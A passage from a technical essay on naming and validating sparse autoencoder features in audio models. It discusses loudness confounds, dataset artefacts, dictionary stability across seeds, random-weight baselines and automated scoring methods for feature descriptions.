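A plot that only marks when a feature is active can leave out most of what a loudness feature does. Suppose a feature has a constant strength of 0.5 in a clip of a humming fridge, 2 in a conversation and 4 in a shouting match. All three plots would be solid bars, so the listener would see a feature that is always active and would have nothing to name. Plotting the strengths on a common scale would show that the feature gets stronger as the clips get louder.

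Filters can remove a feature that follows a low-level property of the sound before anyone plots it. Singh and colleagues excluded features that were active on more than a quarter of the tracks, which would almost certainly rule out a loudness feature.

*Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025), a study of language models, sets a stricter standard. Even if a feature is active exactly when a concept is present, a full explanation must also account for how strongly it is active, or argue that the strength doesn't matter.

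Quirke, Shabalin and Belrose (2025), in *Binary Sparse Coding for Interpretability*, tried to remove the problem by forcing every feature of a language-model dictionary to be either 0 or 1. The features' average interpretability score improved, but reconstruction got worse. The binary dictionaries also had more hard-to-interpret features that were active on much of the text. With scores weighted by how often each feature was active, ordinary dictionaries did slightly better. Quirke and colleagues suspect that the information once held in weak activations had moved into the very frequent features.

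Two studies of audio codecs suggest that the importance of strength depends on the model. Wang, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Interpretable Framework for Neural Audio Codecs via Sparse Autoencoders*, averaged each speech recording's codec representation over time and passed the result through an SAE. They then trained classifiers to tell American accents from British ones, using three versions of the SAE's output:

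- The full output included every active feature and its strength.
- The position version kept the list of active features but replaced every strength with 1.
- The magnitude version kept the strengths, sorted from largest to smallest, but removed the feature numbers.

The table shows how many F1 points each version lost compared with a classifier trained on the original codec representation. The ranges cover four dictionary sizes at the sparsest setting tested.

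| Codec | Full output | Position only | Magnitude only |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| EnCodec (6 kbps) | 16 to 20 | 19 to 45 | 20 to 26 |
| DAC | 3 to 9 | 10 to 12 | 3 to 5 |
| Mimi | 6 to 10 | 8 to 10 | 19 to 39 |
| SpeechTokenizer | 5 to 6 | 7 | 24 to 29 |

Mimi and SpeechTokenizer learn partly by imitating speech models such as HuBERT. In these two, most of the information about accent was in which features were active. In DAC, which preserves acoustic detail, how strongly the features were active was more informative than which ones were active, and the same was true of EnCodec at three of the four dictionary sizes. This suggests that a plot of when a feature is active would be a better guide to SpeechTokenizer's features than to DAC's.

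The DAC result is a little strange because sorted strengths without feature numbers did better than the full output at three of the four sizes. The full output gave the classifier many more values to overfit. The recordings also came from 11 datasets, so if the American and British ones differed in level or background noise, the classifier could have used the strengths to identify a recording's source instead of the speaker's accent. Without feature numbers, the sorted strengths also can't show whether any particular feature's strength has a meaning.

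In a follow-up on steering age, gender and accent, Wang, Feng and colleagues (2026) changed the features' strengths directly. In five codecs, they chose features that were active more often for one group of speakers than for another. They replaced the strengths with fixed values wherever those features were active, then rebuilt the speech. In every codec, setting the features to zero was enough to make female voices much less likely to be classified as female.

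Stronger steering often increased the intended change, but for some codecs and traits the effect levelled off or reversed. Wang and colleagues did not compare position with magnitude, but the reversals suggest that a feature's strength doesn't always control the trait it was named after in a simple way. Steering also generally made the words harder to recognise, so the chosen features probably carried more than the speaker's traits.

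### When a label and a statistic change together

People change several properties of their voices at once, so a semantic label and a signal statistic can fit the same clips. Du, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretable Emotion Control in Text-to-Speech*, generated neutral and emotional versions of the same sentences in the same voices. For anger, they found six features that were active in every angry version and in none of the neutral ones, so the label "anger" seems to fit all six well.

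When Du and colleagues strengthened a single emotion-related feature, the average F0 of the speech rose by 23 hertz and its RMS level also rose. In another test, the spectral centroid generally rose when they strengthened the feature and fell when they weakened it. The feature may represent an emotion that makes the voice higher, louder and brighter, or it may represent only a tense way of speaking that many emotions share. Steering shows how a feature affects the output, which may differ from what activates the feature.

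A partial correlation can help with such cases. Suppose a researcher rates many clips for shouting, measures their loudness and records a feature's average strength. The strength correlates 0.60 with shouting, which might seem enough to justify the name. But it correlates 0.80 with loudness, and loudness correlates 0.75 with shouting. The partial correlation measures how closely the feature and shouting are related once a straight-line prediction from loudness has been removed from both:

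$$r_{FS \cdot L} = \frac{r_{FS} - r_{FL}\,r_{LS}}{\sqrt{(1-r_{FL}^2)(1-r_{LS}^2)}} = \frac{0.60 - 0.80 \times 0.75}{\sqrt{0.36 \times 0.4375}} = 0$$

Here $F$ is the feature, $S$ is shouting and $L$ is loudness. Shouts are loud, so we would expect a feature that follows loudness to show this entire correlation with shouting. Removing the effect of shouting instead leaves a correlation of 0.66 between the feature and loudness.

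The result depends on measuring loudness well. If random measurement error shrinks both correlations with loudness by a tenth, to 0.72 and 0.675, the partial correlation with shouting becomes 0.22, even though the feature hasn't changed. A researcher might then wrongly conclude that the feature also responds to shouting. A curved relationship can cause a similar mistake, for example if the feature follows the logarithm of the level and the researcher uses the level itself.

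Changing the gain, or volume, of a recording is a more direct test. Turning a shout down by 20 decibels divides every sample by 10. The RMS level falls tenfold, but the zero-crossing rate, centroid and F0 stay the same. So does onset strength as defined above, because a constant factor cancels when one logarithm is subtracted from another. The two names then predict different results:

| Clip | If the feature follows loudness | If the feature follows shouting |
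|---|---|---|
| Original shout | Strong | Strong |
| Shout turned down to the level of normal speech | Weak | Strong |
| Normal speech turned up to the level of a shout | Strong | Weak |

Turning speech up too far can clip the waveform, which adds high frequencies and raises the centroid. Some audio software rescales every recording to a standard level before the model receives it, which would cancel a gain change. The researcher should check that changing the gain changes the model's input.

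Gain can affect even a network's final output. McCallum and Grierson cite Sturm's analysis of MusiCNN, a music-tagging network, in which changing only a recording's amplitude changed the predicted tags.

If a feature stays strong on a quiet recording of a shout, it doesn't follow loudness, but it may still not follow shouting itself. Shouts usually also have a higher pitch and stronger high frequencies than normal speech. Changing the pitch and filtering out the high frequencies, one at a time, would test those two explanations.

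### Does a formula count as an interpretation?

A formula can predict which new sounds will activate a feature better than a word can. Suppose a feature's strength is always $\max(0, (D - 40)/10)$, where $D$ is the sound's level in decibels. Anyone with a sound level meter could predict when the feature is active and how strongly. "Loud sounds" would be a rougher version of the same interpretation, but "shouting" would be wrong, because any sound above 40 decibels activates the feature.

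Someone who wants to know whether a model recognises distress would learn little from the formula, because it is not a semantic description. Neither the formula nor a semantic label shows what the model uses the feature for, so this limitation is not a reason to prefer one over the other.

A formula that seems to match a feature is easy to find by accident. Comparing 88 statistics with the 6,144 features of one of the HuBERT dictionaries gives 540,672 correlations, and about 27,000 of them would pass a 5% significance test by chance alone. Combining several statistics in one formula makes an accidental fit even easier. A formula should therefore predict the feature's strength on recordings that weren't used to choose the formula. It should also predict a large share of the variation, and the typical RAVE neuron's correlations of 0.2 to 0.3 are too weak for that.

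A formula and a label can describe nearly the same sounds. A feature that is active when the zero-crossing rate and centroid are high and there is no F0 will respond to almost every "s" in a speech dataset, so both the formula and the label "s" will score well there. A leaking bicycle tyre fits the formula but not the label, so playing a recording of one can help distinguish the two descriptions.

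## When is a feature an artefact of the training method or the data?

A feature is an artefact if it exists because of how researchers trained the SAE or collected the recordings, rather than because of anything the audio model learned about sound in general. Retraining the SAE from a different random start should remove many artefacts of SAE training. It won't remove a feature for the hum of one laboratory's microphone, because the hum is still in the recordings. Both kinds of artefact can have a clear name, so a convincing name is not evidence that the model learned anything about sound in general.

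### Quirks of the recordings

Recordings contain many patterns unrelated to their subject. Software pads short clips with silence, joining two clips can leave a click, MP3 compression discards faint detail, and mains electricity adds a hum at 50 or 60 hertz. An audio model may represent any of these, and an SAE can then learn a feature for it.

The best-documented cases come from classifiers, not SAEs. *Clever Hans Effect Found in Automatic Detection of Alzheimer's Disease through Speech* (2024) examines the Pitt corpus, in which people with and without Alzheimer's disease describe a picture. A classifier given only the silent parts of these recordings identified the disease with 87.6% accuracy, apparently from differences in background noise. On a comparison dataset, accuracy was about 50%.

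Jouaiti and Ma (*All I Hear is Noise?*, 2026) looked for the same problem in five other clinical datasets. They removed the speech from each recording, ran what was left through the speech model wav2vec 2.0, and trained a classifier on the model's output. The table shows F1 scores averaged across classes, weighted by class size.

| Dataset | Classifier predicts | Full recording | Speech removed | Speech removed, denoised |
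|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| UCLASS | Recording site | 0.85 | 0.89 | 0.66 |
| TORGO | Dysarthria | 0.87 | 0.90 | 0.71 |
| DAIC-WOZ | Depression | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0.69 |
| NeuroVoz | Parkinson's disease | 0.75 | 0.65 | 0.62 |
| MDVR-KCL | Parkinson's disease | 0.74 | 0.46 | 0.54 |

UCLASS is the clearest case. Everyone in it stutters, so the classifier had to predict where each recording was made. It did slightly better without the speech, and denoising removed much of its advantage. An SAE trained on these activations could easily learn a feature for one recording site. Its top clips would all contain stuttering, so a listener might well name it "stuttering".

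The evidence for the disease labels is weaker. Removing the speech lowered the score on both Parkinson's datasets. TORGO has only 15 speakers, so a test on a fifth of them covers about three people. The "silence" may also contain breathing, which dysarthria can affect.

Loudness can also be an artefact of the recordings, since it depends on the microphone's position and gain. When Jouaiti and Ma used acoustic statistics instead of wav2vec 2.0, their TORGO classifier relied mostly on loudness. After they scaled the recordings to the same RMS level, the classifier relied on other properties of the voice and did about as well.

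The start of a recording is another likely source of artefacts. The first second contained no detectable speech in 85% of TORGO recordings but only 10% of NeuroVoz recordings. Sadov's Whisper feature for noise at the start of a recording could therefore be common in one dataset and rare in another for reasons unrelated to how people speak.

Some dataset quirks are pairs of sounds that often occur together. *Uncovering shortcut learning in audio classifiers by discovering recurring concepts* (2026) trained classifiers on data in which a target sound came with a particular background. Four of the five pairs showed evidence of a shortcut: laughter with applause, birds with wind, cars with male speech, and liquids with female speech. The fifth, dogs with clocks, showed none. A feature called "bird" could similarly depend on wind, and clips from the same dataset would not reveal it.

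Researchers can also introduce artefacts when they prepare audio. Aparin and colleagues mixed noise or music into some of their training audio, so a feature for speech over music might partly reflect that mixing. Their captioning pipeline also joins short fragments of sound, and a captioner might describe clicks at the joins that were not in the original recording.

Whether to call a feature for microphone hum an artefact depends on what the researcher wants to know. A phonetician would learn nothing about speech from it, but it would be very useful to someone investigating why a depression detector fails in a new clinic, and "hum" would be the right name for it.

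### Dead features and forced choices

Every feature in a dictionary starts with random weights. Under Top-K, a feature that isn't among the $k$ strongest in a frame has no effect on the reconstruction, so the reconstruction error for that frame provides no gradient to update it. A feature that is never among the $k$ strongest, which researchers call a dead feature, keeps its random starting direction.

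Some researchers add an auxiliary loss to revive dead features. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, treat a feature as dead after more than 20 batches without activity, and train it to reconstruct what the active features miss. This puts the feature to use, but the parts it learns to reconstruct may have nothing in common that a person could name.

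Aparin and colleagues trained their SAEs without an auxiliary loss. In larger dictionaries, a smaller share of the features stayed live, but the number of live features still grew and was always at least twice the number of dimensions. For HuBERT-base, that minimum is 1,536 of 6,144 features. The audio codec EnCodec had only about as many live features as dimensions, and Aparin and colleagues dropped it. Paek and colleagues did get usable SAE features from EnCodec, so the training setup may have caused the low count.

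A feature that is almost dead causes more trouble, because a listener can find something in common among nearly any five clips. In *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders*, Lim, Dasari and colleagues (2026) analysed only features that activated at least 100 times in 1.31 million language-model tokens (words or word fragments). That many audio frames, at 50 a second, would last about seven hours.

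Top-K can also make features active when there is little to represent. With $k = 50$, it selects 50 features for a frame of silence, as many as for a frame of orchestral music. Some of the features selected for silence may only be correcting small reconstruction errors, and a researcher who plays the clips will hear nothing that explains them. Batch-Top-K reduces this problem by allowing more active features in busy frames and fewer in quiet ones.

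### A test with known answers

Nobody has a list of the true features of a real model, so Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, made artificial activations from features they had chosen themselves. They drew 3,200 random directions in a space of 100 dimensions and added up a few at a time:

$$x = \sum_{i=1}^{3200} b_i\,c_i\,f_i$$

Here $f_i$ is the direction of feature $i$, $b_i$ is 1 if the feature is present and 0 if it isn't, and $c_i$ is a random strength. On average, 20 features were present at once. The SAEs also had 3,200 features and a target of 20 active at once, so their settings matched the data.

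In the easier version, each feature was present in one out of every 160 samples. Top-K recovered 99.9% of the features. Batch-Top-K, JumpReLU (which learns a threshold for each feature) and Matryoshka SAEs recovered almost none, although they explained about 67% of the variance in the activations. Only 3 of the 3,200 true features had a cosine similarity above 0.8 with any feature in the Batch-Top-K dictionary.

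The harder version was more like real data, with some features much more common than others. The most common appeared in about one sample out of 16 and the rarest in about one out of 316,000. If the samples were audio frames, the most common feature would appear about three times a second and the rarest about once every 1.8 hours. Each of the four designs explained 71% of the variance, but Top-K recovered 43% of the features, or nearly 1,400, while the other three each recovered 7% to 9%, or fewer than 300. Almost all the recovered features were among the most common.

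A dictionary can reconstruct activations fairly well even when most of its features don't match the patterns that produced those activations. If dictionaries for audio models recover common patterns more reliably than rare ones, they are more likely to have a correct feature for a common vowel than for a sneeze.

The artificial features in this test occurred independently, unlike real sounds. Top-K also recovered the most features on a benchmark where they were correlated, but it lost its advantage on a real language model. Korznikov and colleagues suspect that its success was an artefact of the simplified test, so the result doesn't mean that audio researchers should all switch to Top-K.

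### Partly random dictionaries

For the real language model, Gemma 2 2B, Korznikov and colleagues asked how well a dictionary would score if training could not change some of its random starting weights. They compared fully trained SAEs with three baselines:

- In the frozen decoder, each feature keeps its random direction. The encoder can still learn when to activate it.
- In the soft-frozen decoder, each direction can move, but its cosine with the starting direction must stay at 0.8 or more. That allows a turn of up to 37 degrees.
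- In the frozen encoder, the encoder's weights stay random, which largely fixes what activates each feature. Training can adjust only the activation threshold and the decoder.

The soft-frozen baseline came from observing one SAE during ordinary training. After 5% of the training steps, the SAE already explained 80% of the variance, compared with 86% at the end, although most of its directions had barely moved from their starting points.

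The partly random dictionaries scored 0.87 on interpretability, and the fully trained ones scored 0.90. This score measures how accurately a language model, given only a feature's description, could tell which passages activated it. Guessing would score 0.5. The table gives three other scores for Batch-Top-K dictionaries. Probing measures how well the single best feature identifies a concept such as sentiment. Editing measures whether changing features alters one fact, such as a city's country, without changing others.

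| Dictionary | Variance explained | Probing | Editing |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

Korznikov and colleagues slightly overstate the baselines' performance when they conclude that the baselines match the trained dictionaries. No single baseline matches the dictionaries on every measure, and different baselines score best on probing and editing. Across several models and layers, the trained dictionaries explained significantly more variance in all 30 comparisons, and did significantly better in 21 of 30 for probing and 20 of 30 for editing.

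A feature's name describes when the feature is active, which depends on the encoder. Two of the three baselines let the encoder learn, so the one with a frozen encoder is a fairer test of whether random activity can look meaningful. About 30% of its features scored above 0.7 for interpretability, which is far fewer than in a trained dictionary but still a lot for features whose activity depends on random weights.

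One likely reason is that the random weights were applied to a trained model's activations, which are already close together for similar texts. Diwan and colleagues ran the nearest audio equivalent on Qwen3-TTS. A few random directions also got names that passed the test, though far fewer than SAE features did.

### Dictionaries for models that learned nothing

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, randomised the language model instead of the dictionary. They replaced the weights of Pythia models of several sizes with random numbers of the same mean and variance. One version kept the trained embeddings (the lists of numbers that represent each token at the input), and another used Pythia's weights from before training. They then trained ordinary SAE dictionaries on all of these randomised models.

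In the largest model, with 6.9 billion parameters, descriptions of the features scored about as well for the randomised versions as for the trained one, but in the smallest models they scored lower for the randomised versions. As a control, Heap and colleagues fed a trained model fresh random noise for every token, so that a repeated word never gave the model the same input twice. Descriptions of the control's features scored close to chance.

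One measure did separate the trained models from the random ones. For each feature, Heap and colleagues took its top examples and calculated $p_v$, the share of its total activation that fell on token $v$. They then computed the entropy:

$$H = -\sum_v p_v \log_2 p_v$$

A feature active only on "dog" has an entropy of 0, while one whose activation is spread evenly over eight words has an entropy of 3 bits. In the trained models, entropy rose from the early layers to the late ones, as features came to respond to ideas that many words can express. In the randomised models it stayed low, because the features mostly responded to one or a few tokens. The noise control had high entropy throughout, so high entropy by itself isn't a sign of quality.

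A network with random weights can preserve much of the input's structure. If "dog" always enters the network as the same list of numbers, a later feature can pick it out even if the network has learned nothing about dogs. The name "dog" would be accurate and would predict new examples, but it would describe the input rather than anything the model learned. Heap and colleagues argue that high average description scores aren't enough to establish that SAEs find more in trained models than in random ones, though they don't rule out that SAEs do.

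A researcher could easily run an audio version on a copy of Whisper with random weights. Features for silence, hiss and loudness would probably still appear, because even a random network receives different numbers for quiet and loud frames. Sounds have no tokens, but the researcher could calculate each feature's entropy over phonemes or sound classes instead. Low entropy would not show that a feature is an artefact, since a good feature for the consonant "k" would also score close to 0.

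How easy a feature is to name therefore doesn't show whether the model learned it. The name "dog" fits its feature very well, even though the model containing that feature learned nothing. MuQ's feature for the fourth note of the key is easy to misname, but it reflects something the model did learn.

### Training the dictionary twice

The usual check for artefacts of the dictionary is to train a second SAE with a different random seed and see which features return. Aparin and colleagues compared features by the frames in which they are active. For feature $a$ from one SAE and feature $b$ from another, the overlap is:

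$$\chi(a,b) = \frac{|\{i : a(d_i)=1 \text{ and } b(d_i)=1\}|}{|\{i : a(d_i)=1 \text{ or } b(d_i)=1\}|}$$

Here $a(d_i)$ is 1 if feature $a$ is active in frame $d_i$ and 0 otherwise. The overlap is the number of frames in which both features are active, divided by the number in which at least one is. A feature counts as stable if its overlap with some feature in the other SAE exceeds 0.5. For two features that are each active in 100 frames, this means sharing at least 67 of them.

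The paper's main result is that over 50% of features are consistent across seeds. The counts for HuBERT, out of 6,144 features, vary widely. The last column compares the finished SAE with the same SAE halfway through training.

| Layer | Second seed, speech | Second seed, sound events | Second seed, music | Same run at halfway, speech |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | 419 (7%) | 447 (7%) | 363 (6%) | 1,532 (25%) |
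| 4 | 1,768 (29%) | 1,395 (23%) | 1,517 (25%) | 2,495 (41%) |
| 7 | 2,930 (48%) | 2,292 (37%) | 2,537 (41%) | 3,637 (59%) |
| 10 | 4,295 (70%) | 2,725 (44%) | 3,390 (55%) | 5,049 (82%) |
| 12 | 3,164 (51%) | 1,826 (30%) | 2,267 (37%) | 4,340 (71%) |

The paper's main claim holds in only 3 of the 15 comparisons between seeds: layers 10 and 12 on speech, and layer 10 on music. The paper tabulates seed counts only for HuBERT, so it's unclear how stable the Whisper features are.

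Only a quarter of the features at layer 1 matched a feature from halfway through the same run, so something besides the seed must help keep the overlap between seeds at 7%. The other 93% therefore aren't necessarily artefacts of the random start. Some may be dead features, which can't overlap with anything but still count towards the 6,144. Others may have kept changing late in training. The seed matters much less at layer 10, where a second seed recovers 85% as many features as the halfway point of the same run.

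A stable feature can still be an artefact of the data, because both SAEs learn from the same recordings. The speech sample had 749,450 frames from 500 recordings, or almost exactly 30 seconds each. The sample came from LibriSpeech, where most utterances are much shorter, which suggests that the clips were padded or joined. If the extra frames were silence, a feature that is active in padding would easily match across seeds.

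The same overlap measure can find duplicates within one dictionary, which are features active in mostly the same frames. HuBERT's SAEs had few duplicates on speech, from 27 features at layer 1 to 352 at layer 10. Whisper's layer 1 SAE had 793 on speech and 1,368 on music, the latter being 22% of the dictionary. Duplicates can each have an accurate name, but counting them separately overstates how many distinct patterns the dictionary contains.

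Language-model dictionaries also change with the seed. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, found that two SAEs shared 42% of their features in Pythia 160M and 30% in Llama 3 8B. They paired the features one to one and required a cosine of at least 0.7 for both the encoder and the decoder weights. The 70% for HuBERT's layer 10 is much higher but only loosely comparable, because Aparin and colleagues compared active frames instead of weights and let several features match the same one. Their dictionary was also far smaller than the 131,000-feature dictionary used for Llama, and Paulo and Belrose found that smaller dictionaries overlap more.

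Features that didn't reappear in the second SAE could still have good names. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its description scored 0.865. The feature paired with it had a cosine similarity to it of only about 0.1 and seemed to respond to something unrelated.

The number of active features also affects stability. Lim and colleagues trained Top-K SAEs on a small Pythia model with three seeds each. About 64% of the features were stable with $k = 64$, 56% with $k = 128$ and 3% with $k = 256$. Most features in the $k = 256$ dictionary were dead or nearly so, but even among the live ones only about 16% were stable. In GPT-2, Gerasimov and colleagues found that SAEs with an L1 penalty had almost no unstable features, while about 10% were unstable in a Top-K SAE of similar sparsity. The L1 version explained 83% of the variance and the Top-K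 version 89%.

A second training run takes as much compute as the first, so Lim and colleagues tried to predict stability from a single run. A simple classifier using six statistics scored a stable feature higher than an unstable one 87% of the time. The best single predictor was crowding, the average cosine between a feature's direction and its ten nearest neighbours in the dictionary. To their surprise, crowded features were more stable than isolated ones. The method also worked on GPT-2 after they rescaled the statistics, though less well. It would be worth trying on audio.

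### Why an unstable feature may still reflect something real

An SAE can find the right region of activation space and still divide it up differently each time it is trained. Suppose an audio model represents some property of sound in a plane. One SAE might cover the plane with three features pointing at 0, 120 and 240 degrees, and another might use 60, 180 and 300 degrees. Either set can rebuild any point in the plane with at most two active features. But each feature's closest match in the other set is 60 degrees away, a cosine of 0.5, so all six would fail a matching threshold of 0.7 even though the plane is real and only the choice of directions within it is arbitrary.

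Gerasimov and colleagues built an artificial dataset to test this idea, with 80 features in general directions and 20 that all lay in one plane. SAEs trained with different seeds found the 80 almost every time, but a feature in the plane had only about a one in four chance of reappearing.

They also found signs of it in GPT-2, using 96 SAEs that differed only in their seeds. The unstable features occupied a region with fewer effective dimensions than the stable features did, and the regions found with different seeds closely matched. Longer training reduced the share of unstable features to about 8%.

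This doesn't make every unstable feature worth naming. Removing four times as many unstable features as stable ones still damaged the reconstruction much less, and unstable features were more often about word fragments or punctuation. Gerasimov and colleagues acknowledge that their explanation may not cover every case. If it applies, a researcher would do better to describe what varies across the whole plane than to name each direction, much as the rings in MuQ made more sense than their separate features.

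When Gerasimov and colleagues trained SAEs on a GPT-2 with random weights, few features were stable, but the features' descriptions could still score highly. Measuring stability therefore revealed a failure that was not visible in the description scores.

### Features that are active on many inputs

Some features look like artefacts because they are active very often. Singh and colleagues' filter for MusicGen removed very common features before anyone tried to name them. *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* (Sun, Stolfo and colleagues, 2025) studied such features in the language model Gemma 2 2B, and called a feature dense if it was active on more than 10% of tokens.

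To test whether SAE training had created these features, they removed the directions of all the dense features from the model's activations and trained a new SAE on what was left. The new dictionary had very few dense features. Removing the directions of an equal number of ordinary features did not have this effect. The dense features therefore seem to come from the model's activations, though training can still affect how many there are, as Quirke and colleagues' binary dictionaries showed.

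Many dense features came in pairs with nearly opposite directions. Feature strengths in an SAE can't be negative, so the SAE needs two features to represent a quantity that can be positive or negative. In audio, one feature might rise as a sound gets brighter and the other as the sound gets duller. Each would be active on a wide variety of sounds.

Sun and colleagues found functions for several groups of dense features:

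- Some tracked how far a token was from the start of a sentence, a paragraph or the whole text.
- Some made the model more or less likely to produce words beginning with a particular letter. For one of them, 98 of the 100 most affected tokens began with "R".
- One pair followed how uncertain the model was about the next token, and removing it changed that uncertainty.

The features' top examples alone would not have revealed most of their functions. The features linked to uncertainty were especially hard to interpret from the text that activated them. Sun and colleagues found the role of these features by removing them and measuring the model's output.

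The meaning of other dense features remains unclear. Some followed one topic in one passage and a different topic in the next. One pair of features separated facts about a casino from a search for a buyer in one passage, and healthcare from a press conference in another. Sun and colleagues suggest that these features track the current topic, but can't rule out a general meaning that nobody has recognised.

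Audio models may well have dense features for loudness or for the time since a recording began. Before discarding a dense feature as noise, a researcher can search the dictionary for another that points in nearly the opposite direction, then plot the pair as a single line that goes above and below zero.

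## How can a proposed name be tested?

Researchers can test a name by using it to predict which new sounds will activate the feature. The prediction is wrong if the feature is active on a sound the name doesn't fit, or inactive on one it does. Rating the clips that activate the feature most can reveal only the first kind of error. Researchers can also change the feature's strength and check whether the model's output changes as the name suggests, although a feature's effect on the output may not match what activates it.

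### Why a good score can hide a bad name

Suppose a feature is active in 1% of frames. Its name applies to 80% of those frames, and also to 5% of the frames where the feature is inactive. In 100,000 frames, or about 33 minutes of sound, the counts are:

| | Feature active | Feature inactive |
|---|---:|---:|
| Name applies | 800 | 4,950 |
| Name doesn't apply | 200 | 94,050 |

Balanced accuracy averages the name's success on active frames and on inactive frames:

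$$\frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{800}{1{,}000} + \frac{94{,}050}{99{,}000}\right) = \frac{0.80 + 0.95}{2} = 0.875$$

The named sound occurs in 5,750 frames, but the feature is active in only 800 of them, about 14%. Despite the seemingly good score, someone who predicted activity every time they heard the sound would be wrong about six times out of seven.

The 1% in this example is realistic. Aparin and colleagues' HuBERT dictionaries had about 50 of 6,144 features active per frame, so the average feature was active in 0.8% of frames. For the feature to be active in half of the frames the name applies to, the name would have to apply to only 0.8% of the inactive frames instead of 5%. That large improvement would raise balanced accuracy only from 0.875 to 0.896.

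A test with equal numbers of active and inactive clips also doesn't show how often the feature is active when the named sound occurs in ordinary recordings. Researchers need such tests because a random sample would contain very few active clips, but they should estimate that frequency separately.

### Simulation, detection and fuzzing

Researchers who study language models have automated the prediction test. A second language model, the scorer, receives the name and some passages but not the feature's activations. *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* compares several versions of this test, including simulation, detection and fuzzing.

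In simulation, the scorer predicts the feature's strength at every token, and the score is the correlation between the predicted and actual strengths. An audio scorer would have to predict a strength for every frame, which means 500 predictions for ten seconds of sound. Half-second blocks would be more practical, but the score would still depend heavily on timing. Suppose the actual strengths in five blocks are (0, 0, 4, 2, 0). A prediction of (0, 0, 5, 5, 0) has a correlation of 0.92. The same prediction one block late, (0, 0, 0, 5, 5), has a correlation of −0.10, even though the scorer identified the right sound.

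In a detection test, the scorer uses the proposed name to predict whether the feature is active anywhere in a passage. The test adapts easily to sound, and Diwan and colleagues used a form of it when they had Gemini sort 20 new recordings. Its weakness is that the scorer doesn't have to locate the activity. In a mixture of male speech and everyday sounds, the name "a man is speaking" would score well for the "ba" feature that Aparin and colleagues found.

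Fuzzing would show that the name "a man is speaking" doesn't identify when the feature is active. In the text version, the researcher marks the tokens where the feature is active in some passages and the wrong tokens in others, and the scorer uses the name to pick out the correctly marked passages. Marking audio with a beep would change the sound, so an audio version could instead use one-second excerpts, some centred on an active moment and others on an inactive moment from the same recording. A man is speaking in both kinds of excerpt, so a scorer using this name would do no better than chance. Koriagin and colleagues ran a similar test with one-second clips, but they took their inactive examples from other features instead of from the same recordings.

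The comparison of scoring methods also included human ratings of 81 descriptions. Fuzzing had the highest rank correlation with those ratings, at 0.69, followed by simulation at 0.60 and detection at 0.59. Fuzzing and detection each cost at most a fifth as much as simulation. These figures come from text, and the order could change in audio if the scorer can't reliably distinguish similar sounds.

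The same study found that names based only on a feature's top examples were better at excluding inactive passages but missed more of the weaker activations. Names based on examples from the whole range covered more of the activity but were sometimes too broad. Testing only on the strongest activations would miss this difference, so the study scored each name on ten examples from each tenth of the feature's range, plus 100 inactive examples.

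None of these scores has a natural passing threshold. A high average can mean little by itself, since Korznikov and colleagues' partly random dictionaries scored 0.87, almost as high as the 0.90 for trained ones.

### When the feature stays inactive

Tian, Tian and Hu (2025), in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, measured how often a feature is inactive on inputs that should activate it. They studied Gemma 2 2B, a language model, and did so without using names:

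1. They collected 15 passages that activated the feature.
2. They asked GPT-4.1 mini to write ten new passages like them.
3. They ran the new passages through the model and the SAE.
4. They calculated the share that activated the feature, which they call its sensitivity.

Leaving the names out of the request for new passages makes it possible to tell whether the feature or its description is faulty. In early trials, adding machine-written descriptions to the request made the new passages less likely to activate the feature, apparently because the descriptions were too general.

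Most features did well, but of the 1,347 that scored at least 0.9 for automated interpretability, 82 (6%) had a sensitivity of 0.5 or less, including 23 at 0.2 or less. A feature can therefore have a convincing description and still miss most of the cases it should cover. Such features could be more common in the full dictionary, because Tian and colleagues excluded the 79% of sampled features that were rare or needed a longer passage to become active.

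Average sensitivity fell from 0.92 to 0.94 in dictionaries of about 65,000 features to between 0.85 and 0.87 in those of about a million. Feature absorption, in which a specific feature activates in place of a general one on some inputs, would produce this pattern, though Tian and colleagues did not establish that it was the cause.

An audio version would need new sounds that resemble the old ones. For a speech feature, a text-to-speech model could read new sentences containing the suspected sound. For a sneeze or a door slam, searching a fresh collection of recordings would be safer. Synthetic speech may fail to activate a feature simply because it is synthetic. The researcher can check for this by recreating some of the original clips with the same text-to-speech model. If the recreated clips also fail to activate the feature, the synthesis is probably the cause.

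### How AR&D measures coherence

AR&D, Faisal and colleagues' method for naming features in Qwen2-Audio, tests whether a feature's clips resemble one another before it names the feature. For each feature, it takes the four clips with the highest ranking score, $H$, and the four with the lowest, $L$. CLAP turns each clip into a vector $e$. Four clips make six pairs, so the average similarity within a set $G$, which is either $H$ or $L$, is:

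$$E_G = \frac{1}{6}\sum_{i<j} \cos(e_i, e_j)$$

The coherence score, which Faisal and colleagues call monosemanticity, compares the two sets:

$$m = \frac{E_H - E_L}{\sqrt{(\sigma_H^2 + \sigma_L^2)/2} + \varepsilon}$$

$\sigma_H$ and $\sigma_L$ measure the spread within each set, and $\varepsilon$ is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. If the top clips have an average similarity of 0.80 and the bottom clips 0.20, with spreads of 0.05 and 0.08, the score is about 9. The best SAE feature scored 9.33, and the best raw unit scored 1.14.

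A high score means that the top clips are similar by CLAP's measure, which is only loosely related to whether the feature follows one pattern. A feature that follows average frequency could score poorly because its top clips sound unrelated. If all the clips for the "ba" feature contained male speech, it could score well and still receive the wrong name. The bottom set is also somewhat arbitrary, because a sparse feature is inactive in many clips, which all tie for last.

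The experts gave an average rating of 4.29 out of 5 to 50 concepts, selected at random from the 5,000 features with the highest coherence scores. The rating therefore shows how well AR&D names its most promising features. This selection excluded most features with confusing clips, which are the hardest to name.

### What CLAP can't settle

Faisal and colleagues also used CLAP to score the names. They compared the names with the labels of a sound-event dataset and counted a match when CLAP gave the two texts a similarity above 0.7. By this measure, 55% of the names matched a label. But if CLAP fails to distinguish two different sounds, the error will affect both the selection of features and the scores of their names.

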